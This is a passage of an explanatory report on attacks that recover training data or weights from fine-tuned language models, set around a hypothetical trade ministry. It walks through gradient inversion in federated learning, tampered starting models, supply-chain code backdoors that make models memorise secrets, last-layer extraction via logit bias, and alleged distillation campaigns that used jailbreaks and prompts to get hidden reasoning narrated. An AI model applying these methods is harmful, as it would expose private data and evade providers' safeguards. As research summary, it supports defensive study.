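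Better settings closed most of the gap. The average grade for the 32-billion-parameter model rose to 4.36 when the researchers exaggerated the difference between the two models more strongly and removed the cut-off for unlikely tokens. They could find these settings because they knew the planted facts, whereas an attacker would have to judge settings by whether the output looked informative.

Comparison with the base model also matters more for larger models. Without it, the average grade was 3.71 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.82 for one with 32 billion. A small fine-tuned model's output may be enough to reveal what it was trained on, while a large one can produce so much unrelated text that the attacker needs the base model to filter it out. Kocher and colleagues' result on a 70-billion-parameter model shows that size alone doesn't prevent recovery, at least of topics.

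#### Mixing in other text

Adding just one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts considerably weakened the trace in the activations. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade never rose above 2, meaning they could at best identify the subject.

Dilution can also make fine-tuning less effective. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the trace disappeared at the one-in-ten mixture, but the model also learned the planted facts less well. This decline in learning was smaller for the other two models.

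Diff Mining is less affected by dilution, but the evidence comes from one 1.7-billion-parameter model and one subject, cake baking. In many cases, adding web text also moved pornographic words up the ranking, perhaps because the earlier chat training had suppressed them and the new text brought them back. An attacker who ran Diff Mining on the ministry's model might therefore have to separate words about steel from side effects of the other training data.

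## What leaks when updates are shared during joint training?

A finished fine-tune combines the effects of thousands of documents, so any one of them is hard to recover. Organisations that train a model together exchange updates that may each reflect only a few dozen sentences.

The usual method of joint training is federated learning, in which participants keep their data and share only changes to the model. NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* gives the example of banks that want a common fraud detector without revealing their customers' transactions. Suppose four allied trade ministries want a common model for drafting negotiating briefs. They repeat these steps, often for hundreds of rounds:

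1. A central server sends the current model to the ministries.
2. Each ministry runs it on some of its own papers and works out how to improve it.
3. Each ministry sends back either a gradient or its changed weights.
4. The server averages the contributions and updates the model.

A gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would make predictions worse, so training moves them the opposite way. A ministry that sends a gradient has usually computed it from one batch, a group of texts processed together, while one that sends changed weights has usually trained for several steps first. Each ministry's papers stay in its building, but the server receives its contribution, and every ministry receives successive versions of the shared model.

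### How a gradient can contain its input

The simplest case is a single layer and a single training example. A linear layer multiplies a list of input numbers, x, by its weights, W, and adds a bias, b:

z = Wx + b.

Training then calculates an error for each output, which measures how much the model's overall loss would rise if that output rose slightly. Each weight affects the output in proportion to the input number it multiplies, so its gradient is the error times that number. Nothing multiplies the bias, so its gradient is just the error. Dividing one by the other gives back the input:

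x = weight gradient / bias gradient.

Zhu, Yao and Blaschko (2023), in *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)*, trace this observation to a 2018 paper by Phong and colleagues.

Suppose the input is (3, 5) and the error is 0.2. The weight gradient is then (0.6, 1.0) and the bias gradient is 0.2, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives exactly (3, 5). If the batch also contains a second example, with input (1, 0) and error 0.3, the gradients add up to (0.9, 1.0) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing them gives (1.8, 2), which matches neither input.

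### Searching for text that fits

Recovering training data from gradients is called gradient inversion. Real models have many layers and process many examples at once, so simple division rarely recovers the data. The first general method, from 2019, starts with random data and adjusts it until its gradient matches the shared one. The attacker can calculate the gradient of any guess because every participant has a copy of the model.

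This works well for images, where a slightly wrong pixel does little harm. Text is harder because the adjusted numbers must match actual tokens, and one wrong digit makes a phone number useless. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) notes that most gradient inversion attacks also need small batches and full access to the model's parameters.

Newer attacks on text use the fact that a layer's weight gradient is a mixture of the layer's inputs. They test whether a token fits the directions this mixture spans, much as KSTER tests candidate subjects against an edit. The test stops working when the number of tokens reaches the hidden dimension (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token), because the mixture can then span every direction and every token fits.

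*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) adjusts its guesses to be as close as possible to these directions. The paper tests this on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, from the position of a server that sees one participant's gradient. The reconstruction scored 98.8% on a measure of token overlap for a single 16-token passage and 92.2% for a batch of eight passages.

The researchers also added random noise to the gradients. An older attack, DAGER, recovered nothing at any noise level, because it accepts or rejects each token with a strict cut-off. At the highest noise level in the attack tests, TIGER still scored 71.1% with one passage in the batch, but only 19.4% with eight. It took about ten times as much noise to noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, so a ministry could add more than the attack tests used. The tests also assumed the attacker knew how many passages were in the batch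 and how long each one was.

### From one gradient to many steps

If a ministry trains for 50 steps before it sends its weights, the change in the weights is the sum of 50 gradients, each calculated at slightly different weights. An attacker who treats the sum as one gradient at the starting weights gets worse results as the number of steps grows. Simulating all 50 steps for every guess is more accurate but takes a lot of computation.

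Surrogate Model Extension avoids the simulation. Zhu and colleagues look for a single model whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the whole update. They search along the straight line between the old weights, w₀, and the new ones, w₁:

surrogate = α × w₀ + (1 − α) × w₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. The attack adjusts α and the guessed data together until the gradient of the guess at the surrogate lines up with w₀ − w₁.

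Such a point should exist because training usually follows a curved path. In a model with two weights, the gradient typically points to one side of the straight line at the start and to the other side at the end, so somewhere in between it must point along the line. A real network has far more weights, but Zhu and colleagues found that over 90% of the gradients' size lay in a single plane, so the same reasoning nearly holds.

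The table shows how well the method reconstructed 50 colour pictures when tested on small image classifiers. Quality is measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better and pictures below 18 are visibly corrupted.

| Training steps | Treating the update as one gradient | Simulating every step | Surrogate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.9 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
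| 250 | 12.1 | Needed too much memory | 18.3 |

The surrogate method ran up to 100 times faster than the simulation. Its advantage in quality was less consistent on a second dataset, of handwritten characters, where the simulation did slightly better in three of six tests. Both methods got worse as the number of pictures grew. Zhu and colleagues did not test either method on text.

SELECT, the search for substitute training data, relies on the same line between old and new weights, but it doesn't reconstruct private text. Since 2023, most progress on reconstructing text has come from separating more sentences within one update. For example, *SOMP* (2026) reports its largest improvements on longer texts and larger batches.

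### What another participant can recover

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary participant, not just whoever runs the server, can sometimes recover other participants' sentences word for word. The attacker follows the training rules and only analyses the models it receives.

The participant subtracts one version of the shared model from the next and divides by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. This gives the average gradient across all participants. The attacker then removes its own contribution:

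average of the others = (number of participants × overall average − own gradient) / (number of participants − 1).

Suppose that for one weight, the four ministries' average gradient is 5 and the attacker's own is 2. The other three ministries' gradients must average (4 × 5 − 2) / 3 = 6. If only two ministries took part, the same calculation would give the attacker the other ministry's exact gradient.

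To get from this average to sentences, the attack repeats four steps:

1. Find which tokens appeared. In many models, each token has its own row of input weights, and the row's gradient is zero unless the token was in the batch.
2. Assemble these tokens into plausible sentences, using the language model and the gradient of its output layer.
3. Calculate each candidate's own gradient, and accept the candidate if its tokens all appear in the average at about the same strength.
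4. Subtract the gradients of the accepted sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to find.

The researchers tested this on the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, an open model. Four participants each contributed 32 sentences from film reviews. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly and accepted no false ones. It found 51 in the first pass and the other 49 only after subtracting those it had already recovered. In another test, on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, the recovered text included names, phone numbers and a street address.

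Exact recovery lets this attacker check each result, which was usually not possible in the searches of finished models. But the check is less reliable for longer text. The paper's summary reports 100% precision, yet in a test with passages of up to 64 tokens, only 80% of the accepted passages were correct, and with passages of up to 96 tokens, only 67% were.

Pythia and GPT-J are also easier to attack because they run each layer's two main parts in parallel, which makes their gradients easier to untangle. Most language models run these parts one after the other, which required a weaker version of the attack. That version recovered four to six of 32 sentences on GPT-2, depending on the dataset, and seven of 32 on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. An alliance that used a typical current model would therefore be less exposed than the Pythia results suggest.

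### Snapshots from the middle of training

A participant can also save the intermediate versions of the model it receives during training and query them later. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, found that these versions can leak more than the final model. The model learns a participant's secrets in the rounds when that participant contributes, then gradually forgets them as others contribute.

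In the main experiment, 100 participants trained a model over 700 rounds, with 20 chosen at random for each round. The researchers planted 200 invented secrets, such as phone numbers and credit card numbers, in Wikipedia text belonging to between one and ten participants. The attacker knew the words that came before each secret and had three guesses at it.

The attacker must first find the useful snapshots. Unusual strings such as phone numbers mostly change certain weights in the last few layers. The attacker fine-tunes one copy of the original model on ordinary sentences and another on the same kind of sentences mixed with made-up secrets, then checks which copy each snapshot resembles. With only one victim, this method found 86% of the rounds in which the victim took part, and 82% of the rounds it flagged were correct.

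The attacker then exaggerates the changes in those late layers, so that the model reproduces the unusual strings more readily, and prompts it with the known words. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this recovered 125 of the 200 secrets without interfering in training. An attacker who also sent manipulated updates during training recovered 137. The study's headline figure of 71%, or 142 secrets, required the server to send the attacker the victims' individual updates and information about when they took part.

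The version with server help recovered 80 of 125 real secrets from the Enron emails. More than half of these secrets occurred more than once in the emails, which probably made them easier to recover. Exaggerating the weight changes after training barely helped here, so much of the passive attacker's success came from having the right snapshots.

These results would worry the ministries most for papers that follow a template, because anyone who has seen one ministry's briefs could guess the words before a quota figure or an official's phone number and prompt the model with them. A secret in an unexpected place would be much harder to prompt for.

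### Tampered starting models

Most of the attackers described so far only observe the shared updates. An attacker who controls the starting model can prepare it to leak more. Kalikman and colleagues point out that this allows stronger attacks, but that participants may detect the tampering if they can inspect the model.

Tampering matters especially for LoRA adapters. A passive attack such as DAGER works on an adapter only if the batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank, typically between 1 and 64. Adapters also seem safer because participants share far fewer numbers, but *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (January 2026) still described the privacy risks of joint adapter training as underexplored.

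*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around this limit with a malicious server. The server alters both the starting model and the adapter so that different parts of the adapter's gradient each carry one token of the private text, almost unmixed with the others. This recreates the one-example case, in which the input can be read directly from the gradient.

They tested the attack mainly on BERT and RoBERTa, two older model families, which they trained to classify text. With a rank-4 adapter, the attack recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly on three of the four models and did somewhat worse on the largest version of BERT. Larger batches also reduced recovery, as the table shows. The table's ranges cover five datasets.

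| Texts in the batch | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| 8 | 98–100% |
| 16 | 86–91% |
| 32 | 60–66% |
| 64 | 42–52% |

Choosing a smaller adapter does not protect against the attack, because the attack can use several layers instead of one. It worked as well with rank 2 and several layers as with rank 16 and one layer.

MineGrad's main weakness is that the altered model may no longer perform its task. Sami and colleagues did not try to preserve its accuracy. They argue that participants often train in the background without watching the results, and that the attack needs only one round, so the server may have the data before anyone notices. This is plausible for phones that train overnight, but a ministry would be more likely to test a new model before giving it confidential papers.

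Attackers may also target the code that comes with a model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered code made a privately fine-tuned model memorise secrets such as passwords and access keys, and that an attacker could later recover over 98% of them through text queries alone.

### How far does this apply to published updates?

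An outsider who compares two published versions of the ministry's model is in a much weaker position than a participant. The difference between the versions is the sum of every training step, and in joint training it also combines the effects of every participant's data. Even if the outsider could recover a sentence, the sum would not directly show which ministry it came from.

Scale is probably the biggest obstacle to recovering training data from updates. Shrikanth and colleagues tested updates computed from up to 65,536 tokens, and recovery fell towards zero as the number of tokens grew. If a ministry fine-tuned its model on 1,000 papers of 2,000 tokens each, the update would reflect 2 million tokens, about 30 times as many as in the largest test. It would also combine gradients from thousands of different points in training, while the surrogate method has worked for at most 250 steps,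 and only on images.

The way the owner trains and stores the model can also hinder an attacker. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's change separately. When the server used a version of Adam to update the shared model, the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues recovered nothing, although they note that an attack designed for Adam might still work. Rounding published weights to 16 bits is another obstacle. TIGER worked well with 16-bit gradients, but rounding a gradient does less damage than rounding two sets of weights and then subtracting them, because the difference may be smaller than the rounding error.

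Some information about vocabulary might remain after many training steps. If a token never appears in the training data, its row of input weights gets no gradient at any step, at least in models with separate input and output weights. An outsider could therefore, in principle, list the tokens that the ministry's papers never used. The list would reveal little about a large collection, which would contain most common tokens, but it could help rule out names or foreign-language material in a small one.

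Small, frequent updates would be riskier. If the ministry published a new version every evening after a few training steps on that day's memos, each weight difference would be much more like the update from a single round of joint training. The ministry could reduce this risk by collecting several months of papers before each release.

The attack on intermediate snapshots carries over better because it doesn't try to separate the summed updates. Its snapshots already combined updates from 20 participants, each of whom had gone through their data five times. The passive version needs only the original model, the snapshots and a good guess at the words before a secret. A developer who publishes checkpoints from the middle of training gives outsiders both the original model and the snapshots. Publishing only the final version would withhold the snapshots that leak most.

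Tampering can also expose the secrets of a ministry that never trains with anyone else. MineGrad needs a participant's gradient, so it wouldn't work on a published fine-tune. The attack by Li and colleagues needs neither gradients nor the finished weights, because the altered code makes the model store the secrets in a form that survives the rest of training. A ministry that downloads its base model and the accompanying code from a stranger could therefore leak its secrets through an ordinary chat window, even if it keeps every version of its weights private.

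## How much of a hidden model can be rebuilt?

Anyone can copy a published model by downloading it. If the owner keeps the weights hidden, an attacker has to rebuild the model from whatever they can observe, and they may end up with one of three things:

- Exact recovery gives them the parameters themselves, so they can run the model, alter it or compare it with other snapshots.
- Recovery up to an unknown transformation gives them a matrix that would equal the true one if they multiplied it by a second matrix, which they can't identify.
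- A functional copy is a different set of parameters that gives similar answers.

Researchers have achieved all three, but exact recovery of a whole model needs unusual conditions, and recovery up to a transformation has worked only on the last layer of commercial models.

### Recovering a secret base model

The trade ministry's base model is public, so there is no secret base to recover. Suppose instead that the ministry had trained a confidential model on its negotiating papers and used LoRA to make five versions, one per department, that refuse questions about the negotiations. It then merged each adapter into the weights and gave the departments only the merged files. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that someone who collects several of these files may be able to recover the original confidential model, which had not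 been trained to refuse.

Their attack, Spectral DeTuning, relies on the fact that every file contains the same hidden matrix, W, plus its own low-rank change, M. For file number i,

Wᵢ = W + Mᵢ.

The attacker sees only the sums. They treat each layer separately and improve their estimates of W and the changes in turn:

1. Average the matrices from all the files to get a first estimate of W.
2. Subtract this estimate from each file's matrix, and keep only the largest rank-one pieces of the result, as many as the adapter's rank. These pieces are the estimate of that file's change.
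3. Subtract each estimated change from its own file's matrix, and average the results to get a better estimate of W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose the hidden matrix is 3×3, with 10s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Three fine-tunes each raise a different diagonal weight by 3, so their diagonals are (13, 10, 10), (10, 13, 10) and (10, 10, 13). The first estimate of the hidden diagonal is their average, (11, 11, 11), in which each entry is 1 too high.

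Subtracting the average from the first file leaves (2, −1, −1), and the largest piece of that is (2, 0, 0). Subtracting this piece from the first file gives (11, 10, 10). The same steps turn the other two files into (10, 11, 10) and (10, 10, 11), so the new average is 10.33 in each place. The next round gives 10.11, and each round cuts the error to a third.

The attacker also needs the rank of each adapter, which they can work out by subtracting the files from each other in pairs. The hidden matrix cancels, and the rank of what remains is normally the sum of the two adapters' ranks. If three files give pairwise ranks of 24, 40 and 48, the adapters must have ranks 8, 16 and 32. Horwitz and colleagues tried a version of this test on hundreds of combinations, and it was right every time. The test also detects a file made from a different base, because subtracting that file from any of the others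 leaves a matrix of full rank.

The table shows results on four sets of fine-tunes. The errors are averages over layers on a logarithmic scale, and a squared error of 10⁻²² means a typical weight is off by about 10⁻¹¹.

| Hidden model | Files used | Squared error of a single fine-tune | Squared error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ViT) | 5 | 10⁻⁴·⁶ | 10⁻¹⁵·⁹ |
| Image generator (Stable Diffusion) | 5 | 10⁻⁶·⁹ | 10⁻¹⁷·⁸ |
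| Mistral, trained on example answers | 12 | 10⁻⁸·⁷ | 10⁻¹⁶·⁵ |
| Mistral, trained on preferences | 8 | 10⁻⁹·⁹ | 10⁻²²·¹ |

The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public website where users share them, so the attack doesn't depend on adapters made for the experiment. The attack needs no training data and never runs the model. On a cluster of desktop graphics cards, it recovered the 7-billion-parameter Mistral in under five minutes. The attacker can tell whether it worked, because the mismatch they can measure was almost perfectly correlated with the true error.

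In a few layers, recovery was much worse than the average. This problem was bigger before the researchers changed the attack to start with a low rank and raise it gradually. In a test on Stable Diffusion, that change increased the share of layers with a squared error of at most 10⁻¹⁶ from under 40% to over 95%.

#### When would this work?

The attack applies only when the owner keeps the base model secret, fine-tunes it with LoRA, and releases several merged versions. All the base models in the experiments were public, which let the researchers measure the error. In 2024 they knew of no developer that had released several LoRA-aligned versions of one language model, so the attack was a warning about a practice that might become common. They left open the problem of recovering a base model from fully fine-tuned models.

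Successive updates could supply the files. If the ministry trained a fresh adapter on the same hidden model every quarter, a department that kept every release would have eight files after two years. But if it instead trained each update on top of the last one, every release would contain the first adapter, and the attack couldn't separate that adapter from the base. Rounding would probably also make the reconstruction less accurate, because the differences between files stored in 16 bits are no longer exactly low-rank. Errors as small as those in the table would be impossible to reach from such files.

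There seems to be no published successor to Spectral DeTuning that needs fewer files or works on full fine-tuning. *LoREnc* (2026), which proposes a way to protect base models and adapters, still uses Spectral DeTuning as its example of an advanced attack.

### Calculating the last layer from output scores

Customers of a hosted model can't see its weights, but in early 2024 they could calculate one layer of several commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this for OpenAI models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

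Just before a language model chooses a token, it summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to give each token a score.

Suppose a model has a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens. The row for "tariff" is (1, 0), the row for "quota" is (0, 1), and the row for "talks" is (1, 1). Three prompts produce these scores:

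| Hidden state | tariff | quota | talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (1, 4) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The attacker sees only the scores but can notice that the score for "talks" is always the sum of the other two. The table of scores therefore has rank 2, the same as the hidden width. In a real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the rank rises with each new prompt until it reaches 4,096.

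Singular value decomposition then splits the table of scores into two factors, one of which is W multiplied by an unknown square matrix. The attacker can't determine this matrix from the scores alone, because doubling every number in the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden state would leave the scores unchanged. Carlini and colleagues prove that for standard transformers, an attacker who sees only scores can't recover W exactly.

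#### Getting the scores

OpenAI's service did not return all the scores. It returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the scores of chosen tokens. Customers use this feature to encourage or block particular words. An attacker can use it to push any four tokens into the top five, next to the token that was already the favourite. For each of the four,

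score − favourite's score = log-probability − favourite's log-probability − bias.

For example, if a token with a bias of 10 has a log-probability of −1 and the favourite has −7, the token's true score is 4 below the favourite's. (The paper prints its formula with the sign of the bias reversed.) With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 25,000 such queries give the scores for one prompt.

Recovering the whole layer requires scores for every token on a number of prompts equal to the hidden width. To find only the width, an attacker can use the scores of just a few thousand of those tokens.

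| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. Their measurements pointed to between 4,600 and 4,650, but they thought corrupted answers had inflated the result and chose the nearest plausible power of two.

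The stolen copy of the last layer was accurate, but that layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, which has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the last layer has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, and no immediate practical use for the last layer alone. However, an attacker can use the width to roughly estimate the model's size, which companies often keep secret.

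#### How providers responded

The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. One option was to forbid customers from using a logit bias and seeing probabilities in the same request. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it. An attacker can still raise a token's bias until it just overtakes the most likely token, and the bias at that point equals the gap between the two tokens' original scores.

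In 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* still described OpenAI's service as offering both a logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that services that return probabilities have since become rare. It also shows that hiding the probabilities isn't enough if customers can still see the tokens ranked from most to least likely.

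Their attack replaces the scores with each token's position in the ranking and applies the same decomposition. It recovered an approximate last layer from a 70-million-parameter version of Pythia. This weakens Carlini and colleagues' suggested defence of replacing the logit bias with a list of banned tokens. A customer could ban the top-ranked token, see which token takes its place, ban that one too, and continue until they had the whole ranking. But a single ranking of Pythia's vocabulary would take about 50,000 queries, and the attack needs thousands of rankings. A provider can also limit the ranking to the top few thousand tokens, which reveals too little for the attack to work.

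The rankings show how far an approximate layer is from the real one. A model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible rankings, and the stolen layer could produce almost none of the real layer's rankings. Finlayson and colleagues prove that finding a layer that fits a given set of rankings is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known.

### Noticing a hidden update

The geometry that exposes the last layer can also reveal that an owner has changed a model without announcing it. All of a model's score lists lie in a space whose dimension is the hidden width, and this space depends only on the last layer. An observer who saved enough score lists can check whether new ones still fit. In their 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues suggest how to interpret the result:

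| What changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No update |
| The scores, but not the space they lie in | A new hidden instruction, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| The space, by a low-rank amount | A LoRA adapter |
| The whole space | Full fine-tuning |

The researchers tested the basic idea on versions of a small Pythia model saved during training, and each score list fitted only the version that produced it. They proposed the test for LoRA but did not demonstrate it. It would miss many adapters because developers often apply LoRA only to attention layers, which leaves the last layer unchanged and makes the update look like a new hidden instruction.

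Rankings are also very sensitive to small changes in a model's weights. In the 2026 study, Finlayson and colleagues trained a Pythia model for one step on a single document, which changed each weight by at most about 0.0001. The updated model could not produce any of the full rankings they had saved. But storing the same weights at lower precision also changed the rankings completely, so an observer could mistake a compressed model for a retrained one.

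A cheaper way to detect changes is to request one token at regular intervals and track its log-probability. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes this as a signal for auditors to investigate further. The method can't distinguish a model update from a change in hardware or software, and it doesn't show what changed. Providers can also obstruct it. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for requests to its GPT-4.1 models through the reseller OpenRouter, which made each check more expensive.

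Someone watching the ministry's assistant could use these methods to learn when to look for new answers, but not what to ask. The methods would be most useful to an attacker who had already saved the old version's answers about steel.

### Copying an adapter during private training

Sometimes the attacker is a partner in the training. Suppose the trade ministry owns an adapter that sorts letters from the public by urgency, and a regional office holds labelled letters that would improve it. The office can't show the ministry the letters, and the ministry doesn't want to give away its adapter. Several cryptographic protocols let them train the adapter together without sharing either, but reveal some intermediate results to the office.

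*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that these results are enough to copy the adapter. The office knows the public base model and the shape of the adapter, so it can train a new adapter of the same shape to reproduce the values that the protocol revealed. It does this without breaking the protocol's rules. The protocols' security proofs still hold, because they treat the revealed values as safe to disclose.

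The researchers attacked three protocols. SAP reveals hidden states, while PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning reveal only the scores for each possible label. The table shows how often the copy and the original gave the same label after the attacker saw a single training step. The "own model" column is for a model the data owner trained on its own examples, without an attack. Both columns for scores come from PrivTuner.

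| Task | Own model | Copy from hidden states | Copy from scores | Copy from scores, with extra sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.6% | 99.2% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 92.2% | 99.5% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| News by topic | 89.8% | 98.6% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 72.4% | 93.0% | 66.7% | 87.8% |

The 99% figures are less impressive than they sound because two reasonable models agree on most film reviews anyway. The data owner's model already agreed with the original 90.6% of the time. But the attack removed about nine tenths of the remaining disagreement using only 32 reviews.

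Scores alone revealed much less. On the hardest task, the copy built from scores agreed with the original less often than the data owner's own model did. The attacker got much better results by adding 512 public sentences to the batch, which turned the training step into extra queries. Watching more of the training helped little, since using the last 100 steps raised agreement by at most 2.5 percentage points.

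The copy has the same shape as the original, but Xie and colleagues measured only whether the two gave the same labels. It therefore counts as a functional copy, even if its weights are close to the original's. They tested the attack on RoBERTa, an older model, using tasks with a few possible labels, so their results don't show how well it would copy an adapter that drafts letters. They also propose a protocol that hides all of these values during training.

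### Copying behaviour through distillation

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so it doesn't require weights, scores or a partnership. Developers also use it legitimately, for example to make a small, cheap version of their own large model.

The most detailed public accusation of large-scale distillation is a joint advisory from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251A, 8 September 2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they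 don't say the government ordered it.

The advisory describes how the companies allegedly got access:

- They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.
- They sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and unofficial middlemen known as "transfer stations", which hid who was asking and got around regional restrictions.
- When a provider blocked one route, their systems switched to another automatically.
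- They tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as the final answers.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes prompts that asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. This technique could get around a provider's decision to hide the original reasoning, although the narrated explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

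The alleged targets were mostly general skills. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that its overall campaign targeted skills such as software engineering and mathematics. They accuse Alibaba of targeting, among other things, customer-service dialogue, which is closer to what someone would want from the ministry's public assistant.

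#### How strong is the case?

The agencies are unusually specific, but some of the details are inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after the first release of R1. Data from them could have helped only with later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they make the lists weaker evidence of which models helped to train which.

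In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy US models. US officials made a similar claim about Kimi K3 in the summer, and Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that researchers objected, saying there was no evidence for it.

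Two Chinese ministries rejected the advisory's allegations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and also defended distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported the commerce ministry's response and a threat to retaliate if the US acted against Chinese companies.

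None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the foreign ministry did not address the claims about particular companies or about how they routed their requests. The criticism is fair, but silence is weak evidence of guilt, especially when a company may face sanctions or lawsuits.

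Part of the dispute is about whether distillation is wrong, not whether it happened. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to the scale, the disguised access and the breach of the providers' terms. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that US developers themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers for training on copyrighted work.

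### Which route is cheapest?

Distillation is almost certainly the easiest way for an outsider to get a working model. The attack on the last layer cost only a few dollars on small models, but it recovers only that layer, which can't produce text by itself. Spectral DeTuning takes minutes and gives nearly exact weights, but it works only if the owner hid the base model and released several versions with adapters merged into it. Copying an adapter during training is also quick, but only a partner in the training can do it.

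Copying the ministry's assistant would take far fewer queries than the campaigns in the advisory did. The companies behind those campaigns allegedly wanted coding, mathematics and reasoning skills that were hard for them to build. The ministry's attacker can start from a public model that already writes well, and needs to copy only the assistant's tone, standard answers and manner of refusing. The attacker might even start from the same base model the ministry used.

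A leak would take even less effort, since the ministry's adapter file and the public base together give the exact model. No amount of querying would recover the model exactly, so the ministry should put ordinary file security ahead of defending against attacks on its output scores.

### What a functional copy lacks

A distilled copy can learn only from the answers the attacker collected. If the ministry's assistant refuses to discuss its opening quota offer, the copy will learn to refuse too. If pressed, it may invent a figure, because the real one never appeared in its training data. Zhou and colleagues' review cites evidence that imitation mostly transfers style and rarely facts, which suggests the copy would also be unreliable on subjects the assistant did discuss.

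The copy also lacks the traces that the ministry's training left in the original weights. Methods such as KSTER and SELECT extract those traces from a weight difference. If an attacker subtracted the public base from a distilled copy, the difference would reflect the prompts they chose and the answers they saved. Some traits can still pass between models without anyone asking about them, as the preference for cats did through sequences of numbers, but a quota figure is much more specific than a general preference.

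A copy goes out of date when the ministry revises its model. If the position on steel changed, the copy would keep giving the old position until the attacker noticed and collected new answers. If the attacker downloaded a new published version instead, they would get the whole revision at once, including the parts they hadn't thought to ask about.

A copy can't pass as the original under technical examination either. If the ministry's service returned long enough token rankings, an investigator with the copy's weights could check whether those weights could produce them. A distilled copy's weights almost certainly couldn't. But someone talking to the copy in a chat window can judge it only by what it writes.

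## How well can a model pass as a particular person or institution?

Someone who receives a message that appears to come from a trade minister can check whether it sounds like the minister, whether it expresses views the minister would hold, and whether it contains facts that few other people know. If they can reply, they can also check whether the impersonation stays convincing as the conversation continues. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and an attacker can pass some of them without private data.

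| Part of the imitation | What public text supplies | What needs private data |
|---|---|---|
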